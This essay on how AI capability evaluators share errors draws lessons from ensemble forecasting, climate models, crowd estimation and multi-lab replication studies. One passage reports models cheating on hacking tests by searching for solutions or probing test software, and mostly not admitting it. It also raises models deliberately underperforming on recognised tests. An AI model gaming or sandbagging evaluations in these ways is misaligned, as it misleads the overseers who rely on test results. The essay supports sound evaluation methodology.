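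The calculation by Nogueira and colleagues assumes that all the tests for a given problem are equally hard. Some of the missing gain is therefore probably due to the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described rather than to weaknesses the models share, but this explanation doesn't make the actual gain any larger.

Evaluators can work separately, and even use different methods, and still make the same errors. A difference in method helps if it changes which cases are hard. If one team tests a model on short hacking puzzles, a second team that runs its own set of short puzzles in different software will probably miss much of what the first team missed. A team that tests attacks lasting many hours, or watches novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, is more likely to miss different things.

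### AI graders

Language models can also introduce shared errors when evaluators use them to grade answers, as UK AISI does for written answers. Two evaluators could write different tasks and hire different experts, but lose much of the benefit because their grading models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

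Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An evaluator who replaces several mediocre graders with the best model from each company may therefore get more accurate grades from each model but benefit less from using several.

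Kohli's nine judges, whose effective number was 2.18, came from seven families of models. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer counted as correct for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

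When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, judges saw a contradiction that most people didn't see.

Kohli also checked whether difficult items explained the overlap, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. The pairs that were hard for models were mostly not the ones that divided people, so in Littlewood and Miller's terms, people and language models have different hard cases. A human expert who checks a sample of grades may therefore add more than several extra models. By contrast, more sophisticated ways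 of combining the nine votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

One weakness of this evidence is that a mistake in the answer key makes every judge look wrong at once, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But the effective number was also about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Li and colleagues also estimated that an unlimited number of similar judges would match the range of human opinion only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people would, depending on the dataset. Their panel of 32 judges had already reached at least 94% of that limit.

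Replacing panel members was more useful than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, so the strongest judges were partly redundant. To find such swaps, an evaluator needs answers that people have already graded.

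These panels mostly judged short, everyday sentences, not answers about viruses or software flaws. A detailed rubric might make graders more accurate, but if it leaves something out, they could all make the same mistake. Evaluators would have to measure how much their graders' errors overlap on their own material.

### What evaluators already have in common

AI evaluators also share some sources of error that don't come from any agreement between them. One is public benchmarks, whose questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The comparison of open and closed models that included a warning about lucky first scores used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If the private figure is right, public tests understate the gap by almost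 half.

The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to filter out the tests themselves. Two evaluators who each ran several public benchmarks could then agree on a gap of 5 months and both be wrong. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation, since the model did badly on both tests that CAISI described as non-public.

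The private figure could be too high, though. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and those companies sometimes serve a faulty copy of the model. Evaluators who received faulty copies would share an error in the opposite direction. The private benchmarks also included all three reasoning tests, on which open-weight models were furthest behind, so part of the difference may come from the subject tested. Running public and private tests on the same subject, with the same copy of the model, would help separate these explanations.

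Shared software, such as the Inspect framework, is another common source of shared errors. But when more people use the software, more people may notice a bug, and one correction fixes everyone's results. The specification that Knight and Leveson gave their students had already been used and corrected in this way. The risk is greatest when the software is new or when everyone assumes someone else has checked it.

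The models can also cause errors that affect every evaluator. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined had tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating can inflate results whichever evaluator runs the test. A model that recognized tests and deliberately did badly on them would make results too low, and that could also affect evaluators who had nothing else in common.

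Cheating by models is hard to detect. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses a language model to look for cheating and also has people review the records of the runs. The human review matters because evaluators who relied only on language models to catch cheating might all overlook the same tricks.

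Knight and Leveson could count shared errors because they had a gold program to compare the others with. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no equivalent, but later discoveries could partly substitute for one. Whenever somebody shows that a model has a dangerous ability, evaluators who had tested the model for it could check whether they had missed it.

Suppose two evaluators both tested for 40 abilities that were later demonstrated, and one missed 10 and the other 12. If their errors were unrelated, they should have missed about three of the same abilities (10 × 12/40). An overlap of eight would be nearly four standard deviations above that. A few dozen cases would therefore be enough to detect a large overlap, and open-weight models are the easiest place to start because anyone can retest them. The count would leave out any ability that everyone has missed so far, so the true overlap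 would probably be larger.

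## What ensemble forecasting shows

Forecasters can measure shared errors more easily than evaluators can, because they eventually learn the actual weather or death toll. They have combined separate forecasts into sets called ensembles since at least the 1960s. They have tried sharing questions, data, code and even answers, with quite different results.

### One question, many methods

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. Two of these were the Hub's own combined forecast and its baseline, which predicted that next week's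 deaths would equal last week's.

The Hub defined the question precisely. To qualify for the comparison, a team had to predict the deaths reported in each of the next four weeks, for at least 25 of 51 places (the 50 states and the whole country). Each prediction consisted of 23 numbers called quantiles. Each quantile was a death count that the team thought had a specified chance of being too high, such as 2.5% or 97.5%. The Hub told teams which data source it would check predictions against. A team with several versions of a model had to name one in advance as its entry, so it couldn't pick the best-performing version afterward.

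Teams could choose everything else. Some simulated how the disease spreads, while others mostly extended recent trends. Nine models used data on people's movements, and seven explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behavior would change. Because all teams answered the same question in the same format, the Hub could score them with one formula and combine their forecasts with simple arithmetic. At first it averaged the teams' numbers at each quantile, then switched to the median in late July 2020.

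The combined forecast ranked first overall, with an error 39% lower than the baseline's, compared with 37% for the best single model. Nine models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. The combined forecast's lead was tiny, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which single model would be best. The combined forecast ranked first for a particular place and week less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

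This is good evidence for sharing the question and the reporting format while leaving methods free. Evaluators could agree on which ability they are estimating and how to express their uncertainty. But a common format isn't enough to explain why one method beats another. The Hub's models differed in many ways, and Cramer and colleagues point out that the Hub didn't collect experiments in which a team added or removed a single feature. Evaluators who want to know why their scores differ still have to change one setting at a time.

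Choosing their own methods also didn't prevent the teams from making the same mistake when the epidemic changed direction. The models and the combined forecast generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of the actual death counts fell inside the combined forecast's 95% ranges.

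AI evaluators could make a similar mistake. METR relied partly on the long-term trend when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. If a new training method suddenly made models much more capable, every evaluator who reasoned from the trend would probably underrate the first model trained with it.

### Why a combination can beat its best member

In seasonal weather forecasting, combining models has sometimes beaten the best single model by much more than it did in the Hub, where the combination barely won. *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting* (Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer, 2005) studied a European project called DEMETER, which used seven models of the ocean and atmosphere to retrospectively forecast the seasons from 1980 to 2001. Each model made nine forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The project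 shared more than the Hub did, because its models ran on one supercomputer, took their starting conditions for the air and land from one dataset, and were scored with the same software.

Hagedorn and colleagues scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than quoting the historical average. For summer temperatures in the tropics, the seven models scored between −0.064 and 0.095, while their combination scored 0.204.

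Part of that gain came from having 63 forecasts instead of nine. To separate the effect of more forecasts from the effect of using different models, the researchers ran one model 54 times and compared it with 54 forecasts drawn from all seven models, over a shorter period. The single model scored 0.170 and the mixture 0.222. *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023) explains that repeated runs can show how much a forecast depends on its starting conditions, but they can't correct for errors in how the model is built. Similarly, an evaluator who repeats a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct any flaw in the tasks.

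The mixture did better largely because all seven models were overconfident. Events that a model gave a very high probability happened less often than it predicted. Combining models that disagree gives more moderate probabilities.

Two imaginary models illustrate the effect. Each forecasts whether a summer will be warmer than normal, which happens half the time, and always gives a probability of either 0% or 100%. Model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%. We score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the summer is warmer than normal, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

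| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.20 |
| B alone | 0.30 |
| Average of A and B, independent errors | 0.155 |
| Average of A and B, where B is wrong whenever A is | 0.225 |
| A alone, but answering 20% or 80% | 0.16 |

If their errors are independent, both models are wrong 6% of the time, with a squared error of 1. They disagree 38% of the time, and the average forecast of 50% then has a squared error of 0.25. The combination's mean squared error is 0.06 + 0.095, or 0.155, which is better than A's even though B is the worse model. If B is wrong whenever A is, and in some other cases too, the combination is worse than A alone.

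A can also get nearly all of the benefit without B by giving its answers 80% confidence, since it is wrong a fifth of the time. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, finds a similar result with real models. Combining them helps if they are overconfident and their errors are independent. In practice, their errors are often so highly correlated that correcting one model's confidence works at least as well as combining several. Evaluators who now report a flat yes or no might therefore gain a lot by giving probabilities. However, A needs a record of how often it was right to know that 80% is the correct number.

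The best model also kept changing. Hagedorn and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts of sea temperature in part of the tropical Pacific, for four seasons at two lead times. Six of the seven models were the best in at least one of these eight cases, and one was the best in two cases and the worst in another. The combination of all seven was never more than 8% better than the best model for each case. But always using the model that was best most often would have given results up to 30% worse than the combination. Combining the models hardly helped where all seven had similar errors, as in the tropical Atlantic in January 1998.

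### Related climate models

Climate modelers have a harder problem, because they project decades ahead and many of their models are related. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models were much alike if they came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Knutti and colleagues examined the next generation of models in a 2013 paper, also called *Climate model genealogy*. The new models matched observations better, but most were still close to their predecessors, and some used ideas and code from other models.

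Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured how much this overlap matters. They mapped the errors of 24 models in simulating 35 quantities, such as rainfall and wind, for the climate of 1979 to 1999. After removing the error pattern shared by all the models, they found an effective number of about 7.5 or 9 models, depending on the statistical method. With the shared pattern left in, the first method gave only three or four.

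Even that may be too generous for anyone who wants an accurate average. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the method that gave three or four reduces to

effective number = n/(1 + (n−1)r²)

The formula for the accuracy of an average uses r where this formula uses r², so it gives a smaller effective number. In this formula, an effective number of 3.5 out of 24 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The average of 24 models with that correlation is only about as accurate as the average of two independent models.

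This is why people read too much into the models' agreement. If the 24 models had independent errors, the typical error of their average would be about a fifth of a single model's. With two effective models, it is about 70%. Anyone who treated the 24 models as independent would therefore report an uncertainty range less than a third as wide as it should be.

Shared code explained little of the overlap. The nine pairs of models with clearly related errors each came from the same center or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six of these models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. They suspect the rest of the overlap arises because modelers everywhere use similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations. Knight and Leveson's students also made similar mistakes while working separately.

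One remedy is to give related models less weight. Suppose three of four models are versions of one another and make identical errors, while the fourth is independent. With equal weights, the error variance of the average is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5% of a single model's. If the three related models share half the weight, it falls to 50%. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest unequal weights here. The same approach would stop an official from counting three evaluators as three opinions when they all ran the same benchmark.

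Forecasters can also give more weight to models that have been accurate in the past, but they need a lot of data to do it well. In a test Weigel describes with two seasonal models, weights based on 40 years of past forecasts beat equal weights, while weights based on less than 20 years did worse. The COVID-19 Hub similarly found that more complex ways of combining its models were modestly more accurate on average but also more erratic.

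Neither kind of weighting can remove an error that all the models share. Past accuracy is also a poor guide for long-term climate projections. Modelers have already tuned their models to the existing observations, and the model that best reproduces today's climate may not be the best in a warmer one. Weigel reports that many studies have found only a weak relation between how well models match the present climate and what they project.

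### Seeing one another's estimates

Evaluators who keep their methods separate can still influence one another by comparing results before they publish. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what such exchange does to a group. The study put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for two questions, everybody's answers for two others, and nothing for the last two. They were paid for accuracy and got no reward for agreeing.

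When students saw other people's answers, they became more confident and their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who trusted the range was more likely to be misled.

The typical student did get closer to the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby's equation implies that individuals must improve if the spread falls and the average stays the same. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured this in groups of six, where the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a 100-point scale. An official who reads only one evaluator's report may therefore be better off if evaluators have compared notes. But comparing notes adds little accuracy for an official who reads all the reports, and it removes the spread, which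 was a warning of how wrong the evaluators might be.

The groups' slight improvement was partly an accident. Most students guessed too low, but a few guesses were enormous, so the ordinary average was usually far above the truth. For the murder question, the average was 838 and the right answer was 198. Students who had guessed low tended to raise their guesses after seeing this average, which moved them in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of the answers, which gave 174. Estimates of time horizons can also differ by a factor of ten or more, so an ordinary average of them would have the same weakness.

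Other researchers have found that exchanging information can make groups more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) responds to Lorenz and colleagues and cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from others. Arguments seem especially promising for evaluators. An evaluator that learns only that a colleague got a higher score can do little except move toward that score, but if it also learns that the colleague allowed 20 times as many tokens, it can rerun its own test with the same limit to see whether that explains the difference.

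Exchange can also help when people correct for a bias they share. *Crowd control* found that people who estimated large quantities tended to guess too low, but paid more attention to other people's estimates when these were higher than their own. This partly offset the bias and made the group more accurate. Evaluators have good reason to give more weight to higher scores too, since a low score may only mean the test was too weak. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how, without such a correction, exchange can make estimates cluster around the wrong value, which people can mistake for well-founded agreement.

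The effect also depends on who influences whom. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. It concluded that whether influence helps depends on the combination of how far a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed. For example, if everyone defers to one prominent evaluator, the group's average moves toward that evaluator's figure, which is an improvement only if the figure was closer to the truth than the average was.

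Evaluators could keep most of the benefits of exchange by recording their own results before seeing anyone else's, then publishing both the original and revised versions. Officials would still see how much the evaluators had first disagreed, and the evaluators could still correct their mistakes.

### How far the analogy goes

The Hub's teams found out within weeks how good their forecasts were, and Cramer and colleagues could score each forecasting model on more than 9,000 of them. An evaluator may never find out whether a verdict was right. If an evaluator calls an AI model dangerous, the developer may add safeguards, and a lack of harm is then little evidence of whether the verdict was right. If an evaluator calls a model safe and no harm follows, the reason may be that nobody tried to misuse it. Epidemic forecasts have a milder form of this problem, because a frightening forecast can change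 people's behavior and so reduce the deaths it predicted.

Officials can't learn whose verdicts deserve more weight without data on outcomes. One evaluator might miss 10% of dangerous models and another 20%, with independent errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an official would need about 200 models that both evaluators had tested and that turned out to be dangerous. By then the evaluators would have changed their methods many times. For now, officials can reasonably start with equal weights and adjust them for visible differences, such as a token budget that was plainly too small.

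Evaluators are therefore more like climate modelers than weather forecasters. They too have what Weigel calls an "ensemble of opportunity". The climate models in a comparison are the ones that some center had the money and interest to build, and nobody chose them to cover the range of reasonable methods. Who tests an AI model likewise depends on budgets and developers' permission, so the truth can easily lie outside the range of the evaluators' verdicts.

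Evaluators could create some outcomes to check their predictions against. Before anyone runs a model with 50 million tokens per task, each evaluator could predict the result from its own smaller tests. For an open-weight model, evaluators could also predict which abilities other people will demonstrate within six months. A few hundred such predictions would show which evaluators are overconfident and whose errors overlap, but not who is best at judging real danger. Similarly, a climate model that simulates today's climate well isn't guaranteed to project future climate well.

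The two fields also differ in what a mistake costs. The Hub's scoring formula treats a forecast that is too high the same as one that is equally far too low, but missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of a missed danger and p the probability that the model is dangerous. An official who wants the lowest expected cost should act when

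p > C/(C + L)

If a missed danger is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the official should act whenever the probability is above 10%.

With a threshold that low, how forecasts are combined matters a great deal. Hagedorn and colleagues give an example from the tropical Pacific in the summer of 1987. Two of DEMETER's seven models correctly gave a 100% probability that the sea at one spot would be more than 1°C warmer than normal, while the other five gave a probability of zero. The combined forecast gave a probability of about 30%, enough for an official with a 10% threshold to act, but the median of the seven probabilities was zero. A median protects against one wild forecast, which is useful for predicting death counts, but it would also discard a correct warning from the only two evaluators whose methods could detect a danger.

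Even an average can dilute such a warning too much if the group includes enough similar evaluators. If the group had included 20 more models with the same blind spot as the five, the average would have been 2/27, or about 7%, and the official would not have acted.

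## What replication across many laboratories shows

Like AI evaluators, most scientists have no answer key to check their results against, but they can still find out how much a result depends on who produced it. Since the late 1990s, several large projects have tried to do this, some by having many laboratories follow one protocol and others by having many teams answer the same question in their own way.

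### One protocol in many places

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Other researchers reviewed the protocols in advance, and about half of the 125 groups of participants took part in each experiment. For 15 of the 28 findings, the new effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Most of the new effects were much smaller, however, and the median fell from 0.60 to 0.15 standard deviations.

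Results varied little from place to place. Klein and colleagues measured this with tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across groups after removing chance variation. Tau was above 0.20 for only one finding and about 0.10 for eight others. Results also differed little between laboratory and online participants, and between participants from Western and non-Western countries. An unusual location was therefore rarely a good explanation for a failure to replicate.

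Part of this consistency arises because an effect close to zero has little room to vary. Most of the findings that did vary between groups were among those with the largest effects. Consistency also doesn't show that the protocols were good. If a protocol used badly chosen materials, the effect would have been missing everywhere, just as it would if the original finding were false.

Laboratories that study mice have found it harder to get matching results. For *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), Crabbe, Wahlsten and colleagues tested several inbred strains on six behaviors in three laboratories at the same time, using the same equipment and protocols and matching many features of the environment. The strains differed markedly in every behavior, but the laboratories also got systematically different results. In some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

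In a later study by Wahlsten and colleagues, described by MacKay and Anholt (2007), differences between strains held up across locations and over decades. The part of the strain differences that depended on the environment averaged 17% of the main effects for physical activity and 18% for alcohol preference. Evaluators who share a protocol might similarly agree on which of two AI models is more capable but not on how large the gap is.

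Small samples can exaggerate differences between laboratories. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams repeated an experiment on hearing, and the strongest and weakest results differed so much that a single team could have reached the opposite conclusion about the original finding. But those two teams had only 13 participants between them, and the most extreme results from several small groups will usually be far apart.

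### Repeatability, reproducibility and known samples

Measurement scientists distinguish between two kinds of consistency. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same method, staff and equipment. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. A simple model shows the difference:

result = true value + m + L + e

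Here m is an error built into the method, L is an error particular to the laboratory, and e is chance error. Repeatability depends only on e, while reproducibility depends on L and e.

Suppose L is typically 6 points and e is typically 8. A single run then has a typical error of 10 points (√(6² + 8²)), leaving aside any error in the method. If one laboratory averages 16 runs, the chance error shrinks to 2 points but L stays at 6, so the average is typically off by about 6.3 points. If four laboratories do four runs each, L also shrinks, to 3 points, and the average is typically off by about 3.6. The earlier formula for correlated errors gives the same results, because two runs in the same laboratory share L and their errors therefore have a correlation of 36/100, or 0.36.

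Adding more runs or laboratories does not reduce m. To find it, laboratories need a sample with a known value. In an inter-laboratory comparison, for example, an organizer might send every laboratory water containing a known amount of lead, without revealing the amount. If one laboratory's result is far from the true value and the others are close, that laboratory is probably carrying out the method badly. If every result is too low by a similar amount, the method itself is biased.

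Brain-imaging researchers have tried something similar with simulated scans. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that teams' analysis choices led to different results, even though the artificial dataset left them fewer choices than a real study would. The paper suggests that laboratories that can't agree on one method can at least each check their own against a shared dataset.

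AI evaluators could make a known sample fairly easily. An ordinary computer program could take the place of a model and submit correct solutions to 60 of 100 tasks, incorrect solutions to 30, and solutions that exploit a known flaw in the grader to the other 10. Every evaluator that counts cheating as failure should report 60%. One that reports 70% has missed the cheating, and one that reports 50% has a fault in its software or scoring.

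That would test scoring but not elicitation, because the program performs at its full ability without help. To test elicitation, researchers can train a model to do badly at some harmless skill unless the prompt contains a password. They know how good the model is with the password, so they can measure how much of that ability an evaluator recovers without it. This test is imperfect because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to draw out than one that a model has but doesn't normally show.

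### Many teams, one dataset

The projects described so far kept the method the same and changed the laboratory. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and let them choose their own methods. The teams used records of 2,053 professional soccer players and 3,147 referees to test whether players with dark skin are more likely than players with light skin to get a red card, which sends a player off. The teams worked alone at first. They then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own.

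The teams' estimates were odds ratios ranging from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, all in this direction, and nine didn't.

Most of the estimates were closer together than the range suggests, with 24 of the 29 between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest, 2.93, had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, too wide to be of much use.

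The split over significance also exaggerates the disagreement. Two teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.28, but only one result was significant. That team's interval was 1.04 to 1.57, which excludes 1, while the other team's was 0.77 to 2.13.

But some intervals were much too narrow. One team's ran from 1.20 to 1.21 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72, so at least one of them was wrong. Neither team had accounted for the same players and referees appearing in the data many times. Even a properly calculated interval covers only chance within one analysis, not the possibility that another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer.

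Hiring better analysts would not have removed the disagreement. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise had a median estimate of 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the rest, and their estimates were about as spread out. Methods that other analysts rated highly gave much the same results as lower-rated ones. Making every team commit to a method in advance, as CAISI did with its benchmarks, would not have helped either, because the 29 teams could have committed to 29 different analyses.

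Comparing the analyses revealed one likely cause of the disagreement. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's league or club, but the records gave only his league and club when the data were collected, while the red cards came from his whole career. A reanalysis suggested that this adjustment might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The organizers asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without it, then let each team decide which version to keep. A team that made this adjustment while working alone would probably never have learned that it mattered.

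*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) describes a larger project of this kind. Seventy teams, nearly all of which had published brain-imaging research, received scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams had up to 100 days to decide yes or no on nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular part of the brain, and no two teams analyzed the data in the same way.

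| Hypotheses | Teams that answered yes | Chance that two random teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 27% |
| Three | 6% | 11% |
| Five | 21% to 37% | 34% to 47% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with about 50% if answers had been random. Researchers in the field had expected fewer negative answers. In a betting market, people who had not taken part predicted that, on average, 69% of teams would say yes to a hypothesis, and team members predicted 60%. The true average was less than a third.

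The teams agreed more than their yes-or-no answers suggested. Each team also submitted a map of how strongly every part of the brain responded, and many teams with very similar maps gave different answers. When the researchers combined the maps, they found significant activity somewhere in the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses, and support for four of the hypotheses themselves. Pooling the detailed results was therefore more informative than counting the yes-or-no answers.

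In the last step, each team decided how strong a response had to be and exactly where the brain region began and ended. When the researchers instead applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much. Small differences in the maps were enough to put a result above or below the threshold. AI evaluators who agree on a threshold could likewise still reach different answers, at least for models close to it.

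Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that looked like the reverse of most other teams' maps. Four of the seven had not properly separated the brain's response to possible winnings from its general response to the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls explain part of the variation in studies like these. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of another kind of brain imaging, found that researchers' experience mattered, though it hardly mattered among the soccer analysts.

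These criticisms are a good argument for sharing lists of known mistakes but a weaker one for sharing a whole method, because the reversed maps stood out only when the researchers could compare them with maps other teams had made independently.

### Separate designs for one question

The soccer and brain-imaging teams all had the same data, so they could disagree only about the analysis. AI evaluators usually choose their tasks as well as their analysis. The closest comparison is *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020), in which research teams designed whole experiments. Up to 13 teams prepared materials for each of five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. The teams did not know what the others were doing, how the original researchers had tested the question, or what they had found.

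Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants, over two rounds, to the different versions, so differences between versions came from the materials and not from the people. For four of the five questions, some materials produced statistically significant effects in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Even for the question with the narrowest range, the effects ran from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations.

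One question was whether people report having automatic prejudices that they don't necessarily agree with. In the original study, about three quarters of students agreed with statements saying they did. Landy and colleagues combined the results for 13 sets of questions over both rounds and found an average effect of zero, so people were no more likely to agree than to disagree. Anyone who had seen only the original questions would have thought the finding was much more general than it was.

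Repeating an experiment did little to expose this problem. When Landy and colleagues ran the same 64 sets of materials with new people, the new effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the original ones, though they tended to be smaller and about a fifth changed direction. A team that reran its own experiment would usually have gotten a similar answer and become more confident in it, even though another team's materials gave the opposite result.

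A rough comparison with *Many Labs 2* shows that a study's design mattered much more than where it was run. Landy and colleagues estimated that the true effects in the first round varied across designs with a standard deviation (tau) of about 0.49, even after accounting for the question and the team that designed the materials. In *Many Labs 2*, where every group used the same materials for a given finding, only one of the 28 findings had a tau above 0.20. The two projects studied different effects, so the exact numbers are not directly comparable.

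Better designers would not have removed the conflict either. Differences between the teams that wrote the materials explained almost none of the variation in effects, and leaving out the 18 designs that independent scientists had rated least informative hardly changed the overall results. However, those 141 scientists also predicted the designs' effects, and their predictions correlated with the actual effects even among designs for the same question. Experts who can read an AI evaluator's tasks might likewise be able to tell whether the tasks are likely to make a model look strong or weak.

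The teams' results may have conflicted partly because the questions were vague. For example, "Do people report automatic prejudices?" doesn't specify which prejudices, or how strongly a person must agree. The teams may have correctly answered slightly different questions, as AI evaluators do when they have different attackers in mind. A more precise question would reduce this kind of disagreement without forcing the teams to use the same materials. But the answer would cover less, so somebody would still have to decide which version of the question matters.

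### The standardization fallacy

Animal researchers have argued for decades about whether to standardize their experiments. The traditional view is that every experiment should use genetically similar animals in identical cages with identical procedures. This reduces random variation, so an experiment needs fewer animals to detect an effect. Most researchers assumed that standardizing would also make results easier for other laboratories to reproduce. Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behavior, called that assumption the "standardization fallacy" in 2000.

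The argument is that an animal's response to a treatment often depends on its surroundings. No two laboratories have the same noise, smells, microbes and staff, however carefully they follow a protocol. When each laboratory removes all the variation it can, each gets a precise answer for animals in its own conditions, but the answers differ between laboratories. Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009), in *Environmental standardization*, warn that highly standardized experiments may reveal only local "truths". An early experiment summarized in *The Snark was a Boojum* supported this. Animals raised in varied conditions gave more stable results across experiments, and fewer false positives, than animals raised in one standard condition.

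*Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much variation across laboratories would improve reproducibility. The researchers took 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents. On average, cooling reduced the damage by 47.8%, which they treated as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 experiments for each design, with 24 animals per experiment drawn from one study or split among several.

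| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | 95% interval contains the true effect | Experiment fails to detect an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but intervals from one laboratory did so less than half the time. Adding one more laboratory gave almost two thirds of the improvement that adding three did. With 12 other treatments for strokes, heart attacks and breast cancer, using more laboratories again made the intervals more trustworthy.

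The intervals failed because they allowed only for chance within a laboratory. In the simple model from earlier, let σ be the typical difference between laboratories and s the chance error of a single laboratory's result. Ignoring any error in the method, one laboratory's 95% interval contains the true value with probability

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + σ²/s²)) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A figure of 48% implies that σ is almost three times s. A larger sample makes this worse, because s shrinks and σ doesn't. Voelkl and colleagues found the same in their simulations and described results from larger samples as less accurate. By that they meant that the intervals contained the true effect less often. The estimates themselves don't get further from the truth.

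AI evaluators can make the same mistake by running more tasks. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and an evaluator's setup typically shifts the score by 6 points in either direction. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error from sampling tasks (s) is 5 points, and the evaluator's 95% interval contains the true rate 79% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, s falls to 1.6 points, and the interval contains the true rate only 38% of the time. The typical error falls slightly, from 7.8 points to 6.2, but the stated margin of error shrinks by more than two thirds, so the evaluator appears much more certain than it should.

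However, the intervals in the simulations were wider with more laboratories. With only 12 animals, 30% of experiments in a single laboratory failed to detect the effect, compared with 36% of experiments split across three. Voelkl and colleagues recommend using several laboratories only when the experiment is large enough that a single laboratory would detect the effect at least 80% of the time. An AI evaluator with time for only a few long runs may therefore do better to use one good design for all of them.

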